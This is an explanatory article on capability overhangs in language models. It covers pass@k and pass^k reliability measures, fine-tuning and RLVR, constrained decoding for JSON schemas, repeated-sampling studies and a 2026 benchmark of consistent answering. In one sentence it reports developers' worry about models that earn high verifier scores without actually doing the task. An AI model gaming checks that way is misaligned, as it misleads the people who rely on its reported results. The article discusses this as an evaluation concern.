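# Capability overhang in language models: tasks they can solve sometimes but not reliably

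## What a capability overhang is and how partial success is measured

A large language model often gets a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A capability overhang is the gap between what a model can do on some attempts, or after a little further training, and what it does reliably now. People who forecast AI progress are interested in this gap because, if it is wide and easy to close, models could become much more useful without any new scientific idea.

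Document conversion is one example of a task that a model can do sometimes but not reliably. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* tested Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 on converting a 317-page Canadian inquiry report from PDF into Markdown, a simple markup format. The testers ran the same prompt five times, asking for the text character for character, including typing errors. One run changed none of the roughly 70,000 words compared. The other four each changed one or two, mostly by tidying up the text. In two of them, for instance, "would came back" became "would come back". The testers left out tables and did not score the markup, so the error-free result applies only to the wording outside tables.

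Gemini can evidently produce the exact text, but not every time. The central claim about overhangs is that a success rate above zero suggests the ability is already there in some form, and that training aimed at the task could make it reliable. The DAISY test did not include training, but changing the prompt reduced the errors. An earlier prompt had not asked for verbatim text, and the output contained four altered words, including a wrong surname. Adding that instruction corrected three of the four on the next run. Researchers call this elicitation, which means using prompting, sampling or light training to bring out an ability the model already has.

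Other failures recur on every run. Marker, another conversion tool in the same test, made the same seven rewrites in all seven of its runs, turning "denturist" into "dentist" each time. Running Marker again won't produce a clean copy. A little training might still fix it, but the repeated runs provide no evidence of that.

### Other meanings of "overhang"

The word has several other uses, and they call for different remedies. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 321* (2023) that the model had a capability overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". In this sense, an overhang consists of abilities nobody has found yet, and people shrink it by exploring what the model can do. A model could use such an ability flawlessly the first time someone asks it to.

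Older meanings of "overhang" concern spare computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has developed the software, so the first such system could quickly become many. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes algorithms, describing a new one that uses existing machines far more efficiently than its predecessors did. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* says the term has no agreed definition, and the best candidate it offers is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

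Recent commentary often uses the phrase to mean that people underuse what models can do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A companion report, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), tries to measure the gap. It finds that among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, uses the term in much the same way, though one of his examples is closer to Clark's. He did not know that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, which is complicated 3D software, until it did. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, attributes overhangs to the speed at which models improve and argues that slower improvement would shrink them.

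None of these is about reliability. Even if people knew everything a model can do, used it daily and had all the chips they wanted, it would still correct a typo it had instructions to leave alone. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends a more closely related practice for safety testing, which is to measure what a model could do with plausible amounts of further enhancement instead of testing it as it stands. One reason is that somebody might steal or download the model and train it further. Another is that it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting could get the model to do.

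### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ at any token, and an early difference can change the rest of the answer.

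A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours the likeliest tokens. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per programming problem, and at 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps if only one of them has to work. A success rate therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself.

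The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code to get Codex. They then fine-tuned Codex on correct, self-contained functions like those their test required, to get Codex-S. On the first attempt at each of 164 programming problems, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none, Codex solved 28.8% and Codex-S solved 37.7%. The first round of fine-tuning was large, at 100 billion tokens. The second is closer to what people mean by targeted training data, meaning examples or practice tasks made to improve one particular task. The base model is the model as it was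 before the round of training being discussed.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without worked examples. The model attempts each task many times, and a verifier (a program or procedure that checks whether an output is correct) scores each attempt. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In common versions of the method, the model learns from comparisons between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

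Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them with training tasks. Several wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One person also liked to include some tasks with a 0% pass rate, which can become learnable after training on easier ones. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, developers might drop it to make room for harder ones. That is a sensible use of computing power, but the model still fails the task about 30% of the time when training on it stops.

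### Counting successes

An instance is one case of a task, such as one document to convert. Partial success can mean that a model solves some instances and fails others, or that it solves the same instance on some attempts but not on others. The success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at one instance succeeds. It can vary a lot between instances. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) with a success rate of 90% on one instance and 50% on another.

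Evaluators summarise these rates over a whole test with three measures:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over instances.
- pass@k is the share of instances that the model solves at least once in k attempts.
- pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the share of instances that it solves on every one of k attempts.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent has to be right each time. If attempts at a single instance are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k succeed with probability p^k, which is pass^k. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

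Chen and colleagues print three of their problems with Codex's success rate on each, and the formulas show how differently those rates behave over repeated attempts:

| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Reverse a rotation of letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 5% | 39% | under 0.1% |

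Even the easy problem, at 90%, comes out right ten times running only about a third of the time.

An average over instances can hide these differences. Suppose two models both score 50% on pass@1. Model A always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, while Model B solves every question half the time. With four attempts per question, Model A's pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%. Model B's pass@4 is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, and its pass^4 is 0.5^4, or 6%. More attempts reveal an overhang only in Model B. Model A might have one that a little training would bring out, as Marker might, but these scores can't show whether it does.

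For the same reason, one has to compute the measure for each task before averaging, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. Raising the pooled 50% to the fourth power would give both models a pass^4 of 6%, which is badly wrong for Model A.

Real models fall between A and B. In 2024 Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, on simulated retail customer service. It succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had the same 61% success rate, and 61% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others. So GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on many more. A second language model played the customer and caused some of the variation.

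According to the glossary entry *pass@k*, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has the ability "buried somewhere inside it", and much of the job of reinforcement learning is to turn pass@10 into pass@1, so that the model solves in one attempt what previously took it up to ten. Training that only makes existing answers more frequent, without adding new ones, is called sharpening. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. One early round of fine-tuning, which produced Codex-S, raised the single-attempt score by 8.9 points, about a fifth of that gap.

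### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody observes p directly. Evaluators make n attempts at each instance and count the successes, c. Putting c/n in place of p in the formulas is the obvious shortcut, but with few attempts it gives biased results, on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. Chen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator instead:

pass@k = the average over instances of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

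Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and n must be at least k. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn without replacement from the n on record, all fail. Yao and colleagues similarly estimate pass^k by averaging C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The DAISY runs, with one success in five attempts, are few enough to check by hand. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, six contain no clean copy, so the estimate of pass@2 is 40%, where the shortcut gives 36%. No pair contains two clean copies, so the estimate of pass^2 is zero, where the shortcut gives 4%. These estimates are unbiased but imprecise, because one success in five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

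Larger tests measure reliability better. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business workflows, includes 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. But according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run. A single run isn't enough to distinguish Model A from Model B.

A high pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. Someone with no relevant ability who guesses at random on a four-option question has a pass@10 of 94%. Even when the successes are real, a user needs a way to identify them. Given 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose one program per problem by the average probability the model had assigned to its tokens, without running the tests, the chosen program was correct for 44.5% of problems. Verifiers have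 faults too, and Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models that earn a high score without doing the task. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken.

### Many steps in a row

The formula for pass^k also applies to long tasks. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step task 37%.

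The rule can also be used to estimate the per-step success rate from the overall one. If a model has a one-in-five chance of copying 70,000 words without a change, and every word carries the same independent risk, it copies each word correctly about 99.998% of the time. In the DAISY test, however, the risk was not spread evenly. Two of the five runs went wrong at the same "came", and the remaining changes were to another typing error and to the spelling of Mi'kmaq names. When failures are concentrated in a few places, an average p is a poor estimate of the success rate at any single step, and training would mainly need to fix those places.

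## A case from deployed products: exact conversion to a required format

Much of the software built on language models needs answers in an exact format, because another program reads them. The usual format is JSON, which writes data as named fields. A program that records purchases might expect this:

`{"item": "coffee", "price": 4.98}`

A JSON schema is a formal description of what such a program accepts. Here it would require two fields, "item" (text) and "price" (a number), and allow no others. If a model writes `"price": "4.98"`, the output is still valid JSON but breaks the schema, because the quotation marks turn the number into text. The program may then reject the purchase, or fail when adding up the bill.

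Models used to make this kind of mistake often. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a JSON mode, which made valid JSON more likely but did not hold the output to any particular schema. Developers filled the gap with careful prompts, repeated requests and open-source tools. In August 2024 the company released a feature that solved the problem, at least on its own test of complex schemas. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives three scores:

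- gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, scored under 40%.
- gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%.
- The same newer model scored 100% with constrained decoding, which stops a model from writing anything the schema forbids.

This looks like a capability overhang closing in a little over a year, but training only got the model to 93%. OpenAI judged that too unreliable for developers and got the last seven points by changing how the software picks tokens.

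### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding steps in at the point where the software samples the next token.

1. Before the model writes anything, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings of characters are valid.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual. The software checks the text so far against the grammar and works out which tokens could come next.
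3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (this is masking) and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
4. It samples a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and goes back to step 2. Once the object is complete, the grammar allows the output to end.

In the coffee example, suppose the model has written as far as `"price":` and gives a 60% probability to a quotation mark, 30% to the digit 4 and 10% to the digit 7. The schema requires a number, so the software masks the quotation mark, which raises the probability of the 4 to 75% and the 7 to 25%. The model can no longer write the price as text, but it can still write the wrong price, because the grammar allows both 4.98 and 7.98.

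OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe objects nested to any depth, such as a web page whose sections contain further sections. The first time a developer submits a schema, preparing the grammar usually takes under ten seconds, or up to a minute if the schema is complicated. After that, the software reuses the grammar.

The guarantee has exceptions. The model may refuse an unsafe request, or reach its length limit before it closes the object. In a blog post headed *OpenAI*, Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on why the strict setting is optional. Sanders says it makes failures "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can keep printing technically valid text without ever closing the object, and the customer pays for all of it.

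The method also needs a rule that someone can write down before the model answers. A rule can require the price to be a number, but it can't require the price to match the receipt unless the software already has that price. The method would not have helped much with the DAISY Consortium's transcription test, because a grammar that allowed only the exact words of the inquiry report would have to contain the report.

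### Chains of calls and retries

Some programs depend on many calls in a row. If each call succeeds 93% of the time, a chain of 20 independent calls succeeds only 23% of the time (0.93^20).

A program can easily check an output against a schema, though, and retry if the check fails. Suppose it allows up to three tries per call. If the model succeeds on 93% of tries and the tries are independent, all three fail with probability 0.07^3, so the call succeeds 99.97% of the time. A chain of 20 calls then succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the average call needs fewer than 1.1 tries. For many purposes, a developer in 2024 could have made the model dependable with a short retry loop.

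The weak point is independence. A model that always failed on the same 7% of schemas would still be at 93% after three tries.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 with the schema in the prompt and no constrained decoding. After a failure, his program sent back the error message and allowed up to three more tries. The three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 broke the schema on 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts, and all their runs eventually finished. The schemas differ from OpenAI's, so these rates don't measure progress since 2024, but they show that fairly recent models still needed a check.

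Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, failed all 475 first attempts because it wrapped every answer in Markdown code-block markers, which the validator rejected. Repeating the same prompt would probably not have helped. With the error message, 240 cases passed on the second attempt, and 451 had passed by the fourth. In the other 24 cases, the same text field was too long on all four attempts. The early error messages were only about the JSON failing to parse, so in 23 of those cases the model received just one message about length before it ran out of attempts.

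Some of this unreliability was easy to remove. Verma found that deleting the code marks, which takes a line or two of code and no training, made 45% of Haiku's wrapped answers valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by writing slightly too much, for instance 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, its failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. The success rate for a format therefore depends heavily on how strict the format is.

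### How much of the gain came from training

OpenAI's scores can't isolate the effect of its schema training, because the model that scored under 40% and the one that scored 93% came out more than a year apart and belong to different families. The newer model would probably have beaten the older one even without schema training. A fair test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained with the schema examples and one without them. OpenAI also does not say how many examples it used, so we can't estimate how many are needed for such a gain.

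This case is weak evidence that targeted training data closes an overhang, but better evidence that such training can stop short of full reliability. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to get the score to 100% and trained its model for the purpose, yet still needed the mask. A model fine-tuned on *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for generating output that follows a schema, had a similar score, complying with the schema in about 92% of test cases.

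In one case, light training failed to change a format at all. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, was fine-tuned on 2,000 maths word problems, each with a Python program that computes the answer. The resulting model solved a sample problem correctly, but it began its program with a docstring, a piece of descriptive text inside the code, which wasted tokens by repeating the whole question. Fine-tuning again with docstrings and comments removed from the training examples produced a model that still wrote docstrings.

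The most likely explanation is that Gemma's earlier training included many similar programs with docstrings, and 2,000 clean examples did not outweigh them. The fine-tuning followed the standard practice of trying several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and keeping the version with the lowest error on held-out examples. Getting a version without docstrings required selecting for that directly and accepting a higher error on those examples. Gemma could therefore write the shorter program, but standard fine-tuning did not make it do so.

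The evidence is a set of sample outputs from one small model, with no measured rate. It is still some evidence against the assumption that a change of format is the easiest thing to teach. Constrained decoding could have prevented the docstrings by masking the triple quotation marks that open them.

### Which schemas the guarantee covers

A perfect score on OpenAI's test does not mean that the feature works with every schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas and tested several constrained-decoding systems on them. They counted how many schemas each system accepted and how often the output was valid. The table shows four of their schema groups. They ran Guidance, an open-source tool, on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

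| Schemas | Llama alone, valid | Llama with Guidance, valid | OpenAI, accepted | OpenAI, valid if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's system was very reliable on the schemas it accepted, but it rejected most of the larger ones, partly because it supported only a subset of the schema language. At launch, as Willison notes, it did not allow optional fields. Guidance accepted far more schemas, but its output more often failed to match the ones it accepted. A developer comparing the two would need both the share of schemas accepted and the reliability on those schemas, since a system can reach 100% reliability by rejecting the hard ones.

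Providers still reject some schemas. When *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their providers' own schema modes, the providers rejected 245 requests because of the schema. Over half of those schemas exceeded the providers' limits on size or on the work needed to compile them.

### Valid form and correct content

By 2026, models could almost always match a schema of moderate size, but they often filled it with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a reference. On 5,000 records drawn from Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its answers were right in every field. GLM-4.7 had the top score on individual values, with 83.0% correct. The top score fell to 67.2% on text from scanned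 documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. All the models received written text, so difficulty processing audio can't explain the last figure; facts are harder to extract from long, messy conversations.

The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses its points. A softer measure that gives credit for overlapping words puts the best model at 88.7% on the Wikipedia records. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and their company, JigsawStack, has a model in the ranking, though not at the top. These caveats don't explain the whole fifty-point gap between valid answers and entirely correct ones, but some of it comes from differences in wording.

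Enforcing the schema barely made the values more accurate. When Singh and colleagues added constrained decoding for three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same on function calls, which require a model to name a software tool and supply its inputs. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, constraints raised the share of correctly formatted calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct calls by 5.5. Llama and Mistral models that already got the format right every time gained nothing.

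*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) helps explain which errors a mask can fix. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, and constraints made all their output valid. Two of the models had been writing receipt prices as text, as in the coffee example. With the quotation mark blocked, they wrote the right numbers, and their score on that task rose from zero to full marks. Another task asked for two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a single call. A small Llama model made both calls under constraints, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

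So the mask works as elicitation when the model has the right value but puts it in the wrong form. If the model has misunderstood the task, the mask makes its output valid but still wrong, which is harder to notice than malformed output. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of agents that take orders. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-2-2B all produced valid output every time, but their orders were correct 81.3%, 30.7% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. Gemma also scored 41.7% on the test's measure of unsafe acceptance, which tracks how often a model lets through orders it should have stopped.

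The software around a model also affects how reliably it produces valid output. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) tested one model on five business tasks using six Python set-ups. Three of the set-ups produced valid output nearly every time, with average quality scores between 0.91 and 0.94. The other three did much worse, lowering overall validity to 68.4%. Someone who tested the model through only one of those weaker set-ups would have badly underestimated it.

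### Converting one format into another

Conversion makes the difference between form and content easier to see, because the right content is already in the input. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests conversion across a range of formats. For text formats, a fifth of the score depends on whether the output parses, and the rest on whether the expected fields appear in the right places. A file that parses but has lost all its fields therefore scores 20%.

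Most models scored above 90% on converting YAML, a format common in configuration files, into JSON. But all the models struggled to convert YAML into XML, an older format that encloses each item in named tags. Both tasks start from YAML, so trouble reading it can't be the main reason. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average on text conversions, at 81.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

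The preference for JSON outlasted them, however. *Structure-BiEval* (2026), which scores structure and content separately, found that 14 of 15 newer models did better with JSON than with XML. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 10% lower on XML. Every model also handled tables well in Markdown, but two small models lost more than a fifth of their score on tables in HTML. *Structure-BiEval* attributes the advantage of JSON to the large amount of code in pretraining data. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. XML and HTML are also wordier, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

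### Whether format rules harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. Making the format reliable could therefore make the answers less reliable. The effect depended on the task, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on one classification test in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers. When models answered in ordinary language first and then converted the answer, most of them did almost as well as they had without a required format.

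In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rejected the finding on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured output. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024), who had no such stake, found the rebuttal compelling. He agreed that poor prompts and unfair comparisons explained most of the decline for the Llama model at issue, but still concluded that the harm can be real.

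Geng and colleagues then reran three of the disputed reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and a Llama model, and found small gains from constraints. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. However, their JSON put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, so the model could work through each problem before answering. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the mask more than the effect of asking for JSON.

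Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format, then added constrained decoding to the same prompt to measure its effect separately. Across six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths when its provider enforced an XML grammar.

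*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems at first to contradict them about Haiku, whose accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. But Fan's schema was elaborate, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and Haiku often hit the length limit before it reached the answer. The limit doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with one four times as long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the same problems. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

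Fan argues that requiring a format reduces accuracy only a little when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the problem is already near the limit of its ability. The results fit this explanation, although four main models are few for a general rule, and Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate without the format. The evidence for the remedy is stronger, because Lee and colleagues and Fan both found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy.

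The dispute also affects how to interpret a low success rate. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of Fan's hard maths problems in free text, but only 10% when the interface forced it to submit a function call, in which it wrote the inputs without any working. A test that used only that interface would have missed most of the problems the model could solve.

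## Repeated trials of current models

The most direct way to look for an overhang is to give a model the same problem many times and see whether it ever succeeds. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their title alludes to the idea that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually type out any given text. Most of the models they used were weak even by the standards of 2024, but some of the gains were enormous:

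| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Maths word problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Fixing reported software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

The best system at the time solved 43% of the software issues with one attempt per issue. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could be cheaper than one attempt with a stronger one. Using the same agent software, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts per issue, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one attempt per issue, for $39.

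Lucky guesses probably account for part of Pythia-160M's 57%. Brown and colleagues counted an attempt at a maths problem as correct if its final answer matched the reference, and 10,000 guesses will hit a lot of small whole numbers. Luck helps much less in competitive programming, where a program has to produce the right output on a set of test cases. All eight Pythia models failed every programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

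### The power law and the hardest problems

In most of these experiments pass@k rose smoothly with the number of attempts, and one formula roughly fitted the curves:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

This is a power law, where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. Once pass@k is close to 100%, the left side is about equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so making ten times as many attempts divides that share by 10^b. Some curves, such as the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal maths proofs, did not follow the formula closely.

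The formula is puzzling because the chance that k attempts at a single problem all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a small number of very hard problems.

As a simple example, suppose a test contains equal numbers of problems at every success rate p from 0 to 1. A problem with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. Across the whole test, the average chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% of the problems unsolved after nine attempts and 1% after 99, a power law with b close to 1. After 99 attempts, almost all the unsolved problems have success rates under 5%.

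Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means that more problems have tiny success rates and that the average improves more slowly with extra attempts. They checked this against Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 maths problems. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, and the success rates clustered near zero, as predicted. On synthetic data, estimating b from the spread of success rates took roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the curve directly.

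So a smoothly rising pass@k does not mean that a model is gradually getting the hang of each problem. At any point on the curve, most of the new successes come from problems with a success rate of around 1/k. Many of these are too rare to train on by the standards of the developers whom Barber and Denain interviewed. And 10,000 attempts can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. (Researchers also compare pass@k before and after RLVR, to see whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent.)

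### Choosing among the attempts

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Tests can do this for programs, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. For maths word problems, Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes: majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and reward models, which are trained to score answers. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the selection method that improved most, the share of problems for which it picked a correct answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

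Voting stalls when a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model gives the right answer on 20% of attempts and its most common wrong answer on 30%, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The 56% for software issues also depends on selection, since it assumes that the benchmark's own tests do the choosing.

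In some jobs, such as issuing customer refunds, an agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one. This is why τ-bench, the customer-service test, reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied pass^k to much simpler tasks than those in τ-bench. The test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

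The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change the names, the order of the clauses or the look of the picture but are meant to need the same skill. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools, and used two measures for whole families:

- Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with four attempts at each prompt.
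- Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 succeed.

The second measure, family pass^4, falls sharply after a single failure. If a model fails one of its 24 recorded attempts at a family, its score is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at the failed prompt exclude the failure. A second failure at the same prompt lowers the score to 7%.

The table shows the top five models and two others, each at its highest reasoning setting.

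| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
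| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on single attempts but by 29 points when every attempt has to succeed. Small error rates add up over repeated runs, as they do over the steps of a long task.

These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They filtered the variants in a similar way. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. The filter did not target those 16 directly, but it did target earlier models from the same three companies, and the newer ones may well share some of their weaknesses.

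People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried each seed prompt without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers dropped a prompt's family if fewer than three of them answered correctly. People answered 90.8% of the remaining seed prompts correctly, below the pass@1 of the best models on the full test. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 attempts right.

### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

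Leading models solve nearly every family at least once, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models rarely fail the tasks for lack of underlying capability. The scores on single prompts make this conclusion less clear. A model gets full credit on family pass@4 if it can do one of the four prompts, even if it always fails another.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal. The model gets about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and nearly all the rest right every time, so asking again hardly helps. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, solving 83.6% of prompts at least once in four attempts but only 52.6% on all four. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

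The distribution of failures within a family is better evidence for their conclusion. A model that lacked a skill altogether should fail all four prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single prompts is 93.8%, so its family pass^4 would be about 77% if failures struck the four prompts independently. The actual figure is 80.5%, only slightly higher. Failing one prompt is therefore a weak predictor of failing the others. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures have them on just one prompt.

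Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got it wrong on 78 of 108 attempts but made only 11 errors on the other three prompts combined. The reviewers had judged the four prompts to follow the same logic, but that variant must contain something much harder for current models. A failure like this looks more like a gap in what models can do than bad luck in sampling. More training examples might fill the gap, but repeated runs can't show whether they would.

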